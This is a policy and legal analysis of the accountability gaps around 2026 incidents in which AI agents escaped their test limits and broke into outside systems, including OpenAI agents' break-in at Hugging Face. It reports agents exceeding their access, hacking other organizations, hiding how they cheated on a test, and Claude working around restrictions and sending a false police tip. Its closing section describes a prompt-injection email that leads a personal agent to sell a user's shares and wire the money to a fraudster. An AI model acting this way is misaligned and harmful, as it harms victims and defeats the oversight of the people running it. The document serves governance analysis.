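| Unauthorized internet access, around May 26 | About June 10 |
| The alert traced to ExploitGym, June 27 | July 12 |
| Agents' control of the internal server, July 5 | July 20 |
| The link to Hugging Face, July 20 | August 4 |

Only the first of these deadlines fell before the break-in. If the June 27 discovery had counted, OpenAI could lawfully have waited to report it until the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline, if it had applied, would have fallen on June 30, eleven days before the break-in began. The case for reporting the earlier discoveries is also weaker, because the agents had not yet broken into another company's production systems and showed less of the risk that the definition requires.

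No report to the state about the break-in has become public, and Snow's statement suggests that OpenAI did not have to file one. If OpenAI did file one, the public might not know, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and the first annual summary, due from January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymized, combined information. A report could also be very short, because the state's form must cover the date, a brief description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

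California's largest developers also have to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due even if no incident has occurred, so they could reveal a dangerous research model before it harms anyone. But they are confidential too, and each developer largely decides how to assess the risk.

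### What other reporting rules would have required

Three older kinds of rules require companies to report cyber incidents. The duty generally falls on the organization whose systems or data an intruder reached.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|
| State data breach laws | A company that loses certain personal information | The people affected, within 30 days in California and New York; often also the state attorney general |
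| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Covered organizations in 16 sectors, including information technology | The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), within 72 hours |
| SEC rule of 2023 | Companies with publicly traded shares | Investors, within four business days of deciding that an incident is material |

Under the breach laws, Hugging Face would have had to notify people if the agents had obtained, for example, their names with Social Security numbers, or their email addresses with passwords. The laws do not cover source code or test questions. Hugging Face said it would contact affected parties "as required". OpenAI had no such duty toward Hugging Face's users, because Hugging Face was the company that held their data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

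The 2022 act requires no reports until CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover many technology companies above the federal size limit for small businesses. Under such a rule, Hugging Face might have to report an attack like this one as its victim, and OpenAI might have to report it too, because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems.

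The SEC's rule did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face, because neither was publicly traded in July 2026. JFrog was publicly traded, but the agents exploited a copy of its software that OpenAI ran itself, and the rule covers incidents on a company's own systems. If OpenAI had been publicly traded, it would have had to decide whether the break-in mattered to its investors. None of these rules required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

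## Who took responsibility for the 2026 agent break-ins

Three other AI developers disclosed incidents like the Hugging Face break-in within ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement on July 21, 2026. By early December, the FTC, California's attorney general and a private legal group had started proceedings, but no court or agency had held a company liable.

### Incidents at four developers

| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned of it |
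|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organizations during hacking tests, starting in April | Around the end of July |
| Meta | Reached the internet because of a "misconfiguration" and hacked another company | By late September |
| Google | A similar incident | By late September |
| OpenAI | Accessed Australian government websites without permission in June | September |
| Anthropic | Took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US agencies | October 9 |

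*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) says the first Anthropic incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations. An error had given the models internet access (The Next Web, *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*).

According to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI discovered the access to Australian government websites in August but did not tell the government until September, and then through a general email address. One of the sites reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologized for the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises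 for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in Sydney in October.

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covered actions its Claude models took during testing and everyday internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

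### Why hacking law fits poorly

The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a person who knowingly used a previously unknown software flaw to enter another organization's systems would be committing a crime. But the act's central offense requires that someone "intentionally" access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 so that the offense would not cover people who enter a system by mistake.

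A company normally commits a crime through an employee who has the required intent. As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and an AI agent is not an employee. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said in Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) that even if an agent acted intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

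Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar argument to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, he does not think agents act independently of the companies that create them, but he thinks that neither criminal nor civil hacking law extends easily to what agents do. The 1986 act also lets victims sue, but they must prove a violation of the same provisions, so Hugging Face would face the same difficulty over intent as a prosecutor. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm saw more promise in negligence, product liability and consumer protection law, though he expected "a lot of confusing case law".

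FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude all of the incidents above, since the developers were testing or using their own models for lawful purposes. Attorney General Todd Blanche described a broader scope, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. The White House had also cited the 1986 act in an executive order directing prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. No prosecution of a developer had become public by early December.

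Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes covering companies that test their agents recklessly. The 1986 act mentions recklessness only in relation to damage, and a prosecutor using that provision must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer.

The argument for holding companies responsible grows stronger with each incident. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. In July, OpenAI called its models' behavior "unprecedented," a claim that a developer whose agents break out now could hardly make.

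That kind of knowledge may still fall short of what criminal law requires. Suppose one test in 1,000 ends with an agent attacking an outside computer. A company that runs 5,000 tests can be more than 99% sure of at least one attack, but does not know which test will cause it. Courts do not usually treat this as knowingly causing the attack, just as a construction company that expects some deaths on large projects does not knowingly kill the worker who falls. Repeated incidents are much better evidence of negligence, which requires only that the company failed to take reasonable care against a danger it should have foreseen.

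The Philadelphia tip raises the same problem in a different area of law. In Pennsylvania, giving the police false information is a crime only if the person knows it is false.

### How the FTC became the main federal investigator

The FTC can show that a practice was unfair or deceptive under Section 5 without proving intent, so it is a more natural investigator of accidental break-ins than the FBI. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued for restraint toward AI companies.

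In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that the FTC should not penalize the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people could use it to deceive. He took a similar view in January 2025, when he objected to the part of an FTC staff report that speculated about how partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies might affect competition. By the end of that year he was chairman, and the FTC had canceled its order against Rytr.

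Ferguson sounded different at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also suggested that companies describe agents as if they were people to avoid liability for results the companies caused. He still opposed new laws, at least until existing consumer protection and product liability law proved insufficient.

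Ferguson's two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would have been deceiving people with fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents. But the agents were less like a tool than he implied, because OpenAI had told them to solve a test, not to attack Hugging Face.

Within a week of his remarks, the FTC said it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a probe it had begun that summer. A spokesperson confirmed in mid-October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena was a 50-page civil investigative demand, according to *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

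On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was presenting its planned share sale to investors. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name the companies. Anthropic had told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny and that the investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

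Zweifel-Keegan lists METR, the nonprofit that reviewed the OpenAI agents' behavior, as another subject of the investigation. Section 5 does not apply to most nonprofits, so METR is probably more useful to the FTC as a source of documents than as a defendant. By early December, the agency had not announced a complaint against anyone.

### What the FTC would have to prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act protects consumers, but the agents' main victims were companies and governments. For the Hugging Face break-in, the FTC could argue that OpenAI harmed or deceived any of three groups.

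| Group | The FTC's argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unfairness, because poor containment led to a costly break-in | Whether a company counts as a consumer |
| Hugging Face's users | Unfairness, because agents hijacked accounts and took private data | Whether the injury was substantial |
| OpenAI's customers | Deception, because OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards | Whether the claims affected what customers bought or used |

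A business can sometimes count as a consumer. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corporation* (2008), a federal judge in Illinois allowed the FTC to use Section 5 on behalf of small businesses and nonprofits that had signed equipment leases. Hugging Face's losses, however, did not come from anything it had bought from OpenAI.

Hugging Face's users were not OpenAI's customers either, but that may matter less. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had caused substantial injury to bank account holders through a website that let people create checks on any account without proving it was theirs. The court reached this conclusion even though fraudsters had misused the site and many victims had never dealt with the company. OpenAI's case is more direct in one respect, because no outside fraudster was involved. But the FTC would have to show that users suffered more than a trivial loss,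 and the agents mostly took code, test material and login details.

OpenAI could also argue that testing how well models hack helps defenders prepare, and that this benefit outweighs the injury. The FTC would probably answer that the unfair practice was the poor containment, not the test. OpenAI could also quote Ferguson's Rytr dissent on the need to prove a substantial injury.

Deception looks easier to prove because it requires no injury. If OpenAI told customers it always tested dangerous models under close supervision, the FTC could compare that claim with the alerts staff dismissed before the break-in. OpenAI could try to rebut the presumption that safety claims are material by arguing that people who pay for a chatbot to draft emails do not choose it based on how the company tests models internally. The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests it is at least considering a deception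 case.

Even a successful case would probably bring no fine at first, but a consent order could set enforceable rules for how a company contains its agents.

### The California attorney general's lawsuit

On August 3, before the FTC confirmed its probe, Iowa attorney general Brenna Bird announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) says the coalition thought OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

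California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company and its nonprofit foundation in San Francisco (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that the company's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled customers and the public. OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company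 of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. That seems to conflict with the company's July statement that its own security team had found the activity.

Bonta relies on two laws that are much older than SB 53, the state's law on reporting critical safety incidents. One, the unfair competition law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Unlike the FTC, the state can seek penalties for first violations, up to $2,500 each. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can also count violations by how many people a misleading statement reached, which could make the total far higher.

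His second claim is public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. A court can order a company to remove a nuisance, so this claim could lead to direct supervision of how OpenAI tests its models. The claim also suits the state's argument that every computer connected to the internet is at risk. But public nuisance cases more often concern something that already harms a community, such as lead paint in homes, and a judge may think the danger from future tests is too uncertain.

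OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Bonta did not include Anthropic, Meta or Google in the suit, although they had also disclosed incidents. The number of incidents and OpenAI's response to the subpoenas may explain why he left the others out, but the state has not yet proved its account of either.

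Bonta relies on general laws rather than an AI statute, so the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws would have less to challenge. His case was in its early stages in December.

### A private lawsuit without the victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court on September 29. LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and does not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

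Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains how LASST combines two California laws. The first prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. The second, which took effect in January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

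The second law prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The warnings that OpenAI staff saw in June and early July partly support this claim. They show that staff knew agents were escaping their limits inside the company, but not that staff knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

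LASST may also struggle to show that it has a right to sue. California's computer-access law gives that right to an owner or lessee of the computer or data who suffered a loss. Hugging Face would fit that description better than LASST, but it is not a plaintiff in LASST's case or Bonta's. The LASST case was unresolved in early December.

### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the September 30 hearing at which Ohm testified. He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that those on the shared message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had also spent days trying to hide how they cheated on the test. This matters for liability because the better agents are at hiding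 what they do, the harder it is to prove that their developer knew.

Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have since introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for agents' hacking. The administration has not sided entirely with the companies, however. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI companies were asking for.

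### The White House accord and the missing cybersecurity agency

President Trump rejected calls for much stricter oversight but announced plans for an AI task force. On September 29 he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

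The accord creates no new penalties, but Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments. If a company publicly promised to hire an auditor and did not, the FTC could call the promise deceptive, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. The president can now probably remove FTC commissioners at will, so the White House has considerable influence over whether the agency enforces a deal the White House made.

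CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had no visible role in the task force by early November. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the administration left CISA out when it discussed the task force publicly. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos had asked for a clearer federal point of contact for operators under attack.

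CISA did help write guidance. On May 1, before the first known escape by OpenAI's agents, CISA (2026) announced advice on adopting AI agents carefully, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In October, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The practices are voluntary, so they do not require developers to report incidents.

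European authorities also responded cautiously at first. The EU has new powers to enforce its AI law but only a small team to use them. It opened talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer. In August a British regulator said only that it was monitoring developments.

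## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares nine cases. It gives the number of days from each incident to the first public order, charge or official finding about it, excluding letters and announcements that an agency was investigating. "Developer" means whoever built the system.

| Case | Who noticed first | Authorities with power | Days to first official act | Who paid a penalty, and for what | Did anyone reach the developer? | Did a rule change? |
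|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Traders, at once | SEC, CFTC | 12 (joint findings) | Navinder Sarao, for spoofing and wire fraud | Prosecutors charged Sarao's programmer but won no conviction | Yes: trading halts and price bands |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Traders, the same morning | SEC | 441 (settlement) | Knight, for weak controls | Yes | No; the rule dated from 2010 |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | The woman whose number appeared | FCC, Justice Department, state attorneys general | 16 (orders to two companies) | Steve Kramer, for false caller ID (apparently unpaid); Lingo, for vouching for the number | No | Yes: FCC ruling on AI voices |
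| Arup theft, 2024 | The employee who paid | Hong Kong police; in the US, 13 agencies work on scams | None known | Nobody known | No | No binding US rule |
| Epic Sepsis Model | University researchers | FDA, if the model was a device | About 460 from the Michigan study (general guidance) | Nobody | No | Guidance only |
| nH Predict | Patients' families and journalists | CMS; for other plans, the Labor Department or states | No clear start date | Nobody so far | Only through the families' lawsuit | Yes: Medicare limits from 2024 |
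| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise, within hours | NHTSA, California's DMV and utilities commission | 22 (permit suspension) | Cruise, for incomplete and false reports | Yes | Federal crash reporting became looser |
| Character.AI | Families | FTC, state attorneys general | About 560 (FTC questions) | Nobody; several families settled | Yes, mainly through lawsuits | Yes: state chatbot laws |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | Justice Department, FTC, state attorneys general | About 80 (California subpoena) | Nobody so far | California has sued | No binding rule |

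In every case, government agencies depended on someone else to notice the problem and tell them about it. In the Cruise case, the company left out the most important fact.

Most of the fines, including Kramer's and Cruise's, were also for something other than the central harm. Only Knight paid a regulator for the failure that caused the harm, although California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits partly because of how the car behaved.

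Authorities had more success with developers that ran their own systems, as Knight and Cruise did, than with companies that supplied a tool to someone else. The tool suppliers ElevenLabs and Epic paid nothing. In 2019, prosecutors dropped their case against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company adapted Sarao's trading program, after a jury could not agree on a verdict.

### Five forms of failure

Responsibility broke down in five different ways, and several cases involved more than one.

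| Form of failure | What goes wrong | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by statute | The law leaves out the product, person or business | Robocall, Arup, Epic, Character.AI |
| Power split by instrument or payer | Similar conduct falls under different rules | Flash crash, nH Predict |
| Many agencies without a leader | Several could act and none has to | Arup, Hugging Face |
| A law that requires intent | Nobody can show that a person meant the harm | Flash crash, Hugging Face |
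| Power without timely information | The agency that could act does not know enough | Epic, nH Predict, Cruise, Hugging Face |

Knight, with one regulator and a rule that did not require intent, fits none of these.

Some of the assignments are debatable. Even a single agency with the combined powers of the SEC and CFTC would have had no rule against the fund company's sale in the flash crash, although the case looks like a classic example of split power. The split did more harm afterwards, when it made the crash harder to reconstruct and left the two markets with different safeguards. With nH Predict, the split by payer determines which patients are protected. It doesn't explain why denials rose inside Medicare Advantage, where CMS had most of the power but saw only insurers' overall denial rates.

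The Hugging Face break-in combines three of the forms, and fixing any one of them would have left the other two.

### Whether overlap catches errors or lets agencies wait

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in 1969. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his argument, which borrows John von Neumann's result that a system's chance of failure shrinks exponentially as a designer adds backups. If regulators work independently and each misses 40% of problems, two will both miss 16%, and three will all miss about 6%.

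That calculation assumes the agencies act independently. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of economic theories about how legislatures set up agencies, compares overlap to an airliner's spare engines. But unlike engines, officials might work less hard if they know there is a backup. A legislature often sees only whether policy succeeded or failed, so it can't easily tell which agency did the work.

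William Buzbee, a law professor, argues that when several regulators share a problem, waiting is the safer choice for each of them. The public is unlikely to blame any one regulator for leaving things as they are, and a regulator that does act cannot control the others, whose decisions may make its own rules ineffective.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on who is right. In the middle column, all agencies are assumed to rely on the same misleading source in one in five cases. In the last column, agencies are assumed to miss 80% of problems once they can wait for one another.

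| Number of agencies | All miss it: independent, 40% each | All miss it: one case in five has a shared bad source | All miss it: each waits for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 33% | 64% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 51% |

If the agencies all rely on the same bad source, adding more agencies cannot bring the failure rate below 20%. If each agency waits for the others to act, three agencies do worse than one. Three agencies would do as well as one if each missed about 74% of problems, so agencies can become much less diligent before overlap does net harm.

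Payment scams come closest to Buzbee's prediction, because the FBI and the CFPB each waited for someone else to act first when GAO pressed for a common strategy. The robocall case is a counterexample, since the FCC and New Hampshire issued orders on the same day.

Buzbee's reasoning can explain both the fast responses and the slow ones. Officials get credit for stopping phone calls that impersonate the president two days before a primary, and blame for ignoring them, whereas the harm from scams is spread over millions of victims and many years. In the table of cases, all three responses that came within a month followed an event on a single day. But gradual harms are also harder to notice, so the slow responses to them don't prove that agencies were waiting for one another.

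Landau's argument is strongest where the backup is a state. When the CFPB dropped its case over Zelle, New York's attorney general brought her own. California sued OpenAI while the FTC was still collecting documents. State attorneys general answer to different voters and can use similar consumer laws, so they are about as close to an independent backup as American regulation gets. This also fits a model by the political scientist Michael Ting, which Gersen summarizes, where overlap helps a legislature most when the agencies' aims are far from its own. When their aims are close to the legislature's, overlap can make matters worse because free-riding is then the main problem.

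Most of the overlap in the cases was not of this kind. San Francisco officials and NHTSA both had early evidence against Cruise, but neither could suspend its permits, so neither could substitute for an agency with that power.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) avoids the word "redundancy" and distinguishes four arrangements. Agencies may have essentially the same function, as the FTC and the Justice Department do in antitrust. They may do related jobs for different products, as in food safety, which involves fifteen agencies. They may have different missions but need one another for certain tasks. Or they may all have to approve the same activity.

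Freeman and Rossi treat that last arrangement as the one with the most severe coordination problems, because any single agency can block the activity. That is a serious drawback when the activity is building a power line, but it was useful to regulators in the Cruise case. Cruise's driverless taxi service needed two state permits, so the DMV could end the service without persuading anyone else.

### Why legislatures divide power, and why merging agencies may not help

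Gersen describes two choices a legislature makes when it assigns power over a subject: whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover the whole subject or only part of it. He calls the gap left by partial coverage "underlap". Legislators may create an overlap or a gap on purpose. Overlap can make agencies compete for budgets and territory, and it forces an industry to win over several regulators instead of one. It can also be left over from old compromises, when different interest groups got their way at different times. An unclear boundary may also be useful if it encourages agencies to build expertise so they can claim jurisdiction.

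The cases show little sign of agencies competing for authority over AI. The Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule on deepfakes, and California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not need a report. The exceptions include the FDA's 2022 guidance on sepsis alarms and the FCC's proposal on AI in political ads. Gersen himself doubts that agencies always try to expand, citing the Environmental Protection Agency, which once insisted it had no power over greenhouse gases. Agencies also have less to gain from claiming authority under unclear statutes since *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to their interpretations.

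Congress created some of the gaps deliberately, by exempting certain clinical software in 2016 and leaving banks out of Section 5. Others look accidental, since Congress was not thinking about cloned voices when it passed the 1978 law on electronic payments. Freeman and Rossi expect this mixture because successive Congresses add new powers on top of old ones, and the result may be something no Congress would vote for as a whole. They think a gap's origin matters when trying to fix it, because members of Congress will defend a division of power that benefits them but may welcome help with one that nobody intended.

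The two scholars give three reasons to prefer coordination over merging agencies:

- Congress rarely agrees to a merger. Even after the 2008 financial crisis it rejected proposals to combine the SEC and the CFTC. The great exception, the Department of Homeland Security, followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.
- A president cannot carry out a large reorganization without Congress.
- A merger may only move the problem indoors. Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than 40 agencies, and disputes over drug trafficking and immigration work continued.

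The medical cases support the third reason. The FDA, CMS, the Office for Civil Rights and the office that certifies health-records software all belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, but their powers over algorithms differed according to a product's purpose, who paid for the care and whether the complaint concerned discrimination.

Even on Freeman and Rossi's argument, coordination can only help agencies use the powers they already have, as it did in tracing the robocall. Regular meetings between the FDA and the FTC would not have given a 14-year-old user of Character.AI a federal safeguard designed for teenagers who use chatbots.

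### What separated quick responses from slow ones

Having an identifiable company to pursue made little difference to how quickly officials acted. They took more than a year to act publicly on Character.AI and the Epic model, even though the makers of both were known. In the robocall case, they issued orders after 16 days, although the caller's identity was unknown at first.

Mandatory reports did not explain the fastest responses either. Cruise's first federal crash report left out the dragging, so the reporting duty helped only later, when it gave regulators grounds for a penalty. Early on, regulators got more use from records that the companies had not written, such as the call traces in the robocall case and the video from Cruise's car, although Cruise controlled who saw the video and when.

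Control over a permit helped an agency most once it had the facts, as the DMV did when it acted against Cruise and later Waymo. The FCC had a similar power in the robocall case because it could let other carriers block all of Lingo's traffic. No regulator had a comparable power over a companion chatbot, a sepsis model or an AI developer's internal tests.

The effect of sharing data is harder to judge. The SEC and CFTC staffs pooled their data after the flash crash and published preliminary findings in 12 days. That was the fastest official act in the table, but it offered an explanation and did not order anyone to act. Their final report came 147 days after the crash, and the charges against Sarao came almost five years after it.

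The 441 days in the Knight case also call for caution. Knight's faulty trading ended the same morning, so the SEC had no emergency to stop and went straight to a penalty. That delay is less unusual when compared with the time other penalties took. Lingo settled with the FCC 213 days after the robocall, and Cruise's first fine came 262 days after its crash. By December 5, 2026, only 145 days had passed since the Hugging Face break-in ended, so the lack of a penalty against OpenAI by then is weak evidence that the authorities have failed.

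### The study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) covers a much larger sample but addresses a different question. It examines whether reports of AI incidents contain evidence of nine duties, such as monitoring a system after release. The duties come from the European Union's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The study started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. It checked for evidence of the duties using keyword searches and the database's own labels.

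Mumtaz and colleagues flagged 47 incidents, or 9.8%, as non-compliant under two or more frameworks. For each pair of frameworks, between 2.2% and 11.3% of the incidents flagged under either were flagged under both. They conclude that having several sets of rules does not by default create a safety net.

The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, partly because so few incidents were classed as non-compliant with the GDPR. The paper treats the GDPR as applying to 219 incidents, but the public reports contained too little information to classify 92.2% of them. Only 4.1%, about nine incidents, were classed as non-compliant, compared with about 370 under the AI Act's monitoring duty. Even if all nine were among the 370, the overlap would be only 2.4%.

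"Non-compliant" is also used loosely here, usually to mean that news reports did not mention a safeguard, which the company might still have had. The AI Act became law only in 2024, and the American framework is voluntary.

Frameworks also differ from agencies. A framework is a list of duties, whereas an agency has a budget and investigators and may wait for another agency to act first. The study can suggest that different rules cover different aspects of an incident, but it cannot show whether the FTC and the FDA would have left the same case to each other. It also excluded scams, impersonation and malicious misuse, so incidents like the robocall and the Arup theft would not have qualified.

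The finding most relevant to the nine cases is that organizations' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Users, journalists, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the rest to light. According to the study, organizations complied at least partly with the AI Act's monitoring duty in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. Part of that gap comes from the coding, which used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring.

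The 480 incidents and the nine cases share a bias because all of them became public. If a hospital turns off a bad alarm after one call from a regulator, the episode may never enter any database. Knight is the only one of the nine cases in which a single agency was clearly in charge, and there may be hundreds of similar matters that an agency resolved quietly. Comparing the nine cases with those matters would probably make divided responsibility look worse than it does here, but nobody has counted them. Harms that no one noticed are also missing, and some may have occurred in areas that no agency was monitoring.

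## What the cases predict for harm caused by autonomous agents

Nine cases are too few to measure how often divided responsibility goes wrong, but they can support predictions that later incidents could disprove. These predictions concern autonomous agents, which are AI systems that act toward a goal without a person approving each step.

Epic's model only scored patients, and Sarao's program only placed futures orders. A personal agent can book a doctor, move savings and email an employer, so a single task can cross several regulators' boundaries. Different companies may develop the model, build the agent around it and deploy it for customers. The agent may also cause harm that nobody intended. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude lost over $1,000 running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it also gave away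 a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

According to CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's personal agent, Muse, in about six weeks. Fortune reported that on December 2 OpenAI opened its own personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

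Some banks have already seen unauthorized activity by AI agents and are rewriting their terms to ban them, according to *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and that Bank of America is limiting their access until it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorize. The banks also have a commercial motive, since an agent could move a customer's idle deposits somewhere that pays more interest.

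### One malicious email and four kinds of regulator

Suppose a woman in California connects a personal agent to her email, her brokerage account, her pharmacy and a small bank that still allows agents. A fraudster emails her hidden instructions for any AI system that reads the message, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions are to sell her investments, send the proceeds to a certain account and cancel all recurring orders to free up cash.

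The agent sells shares worth $40,000, which she bought years ago for $30,000, and wires all the proceeds to the fraudster. It also cancels the repeat prescription for her blood pressure medicine, and she ends up in the hospital. She owes $1,500 in tax (15% of the $10,000 gain) and $2,500 of the hospital bill, so the email costs her $44,000 in total.

| What the agent does | Her loss | Who has power | Why that may not help |
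|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the email | None yet | Justice Department over the fraudster; FTC and state attorneys general over the agent's maker | The fraudster may be abroad; no specific federal rule says how well an agent must resist such emails |
| Sells the shares | $1,500 | SEC and FINRA over the broker | The order came through her own account |
| Wires the money | $40,000 | Bank supervisors; perhaps the CFPB | The bank made its usual checks |
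| Cancels the prescription | $2,500 | State pharmacy board; FDA if the agent is a medical device | The pharmacy followed a customer's request; nobody sold the agent as a medical product |

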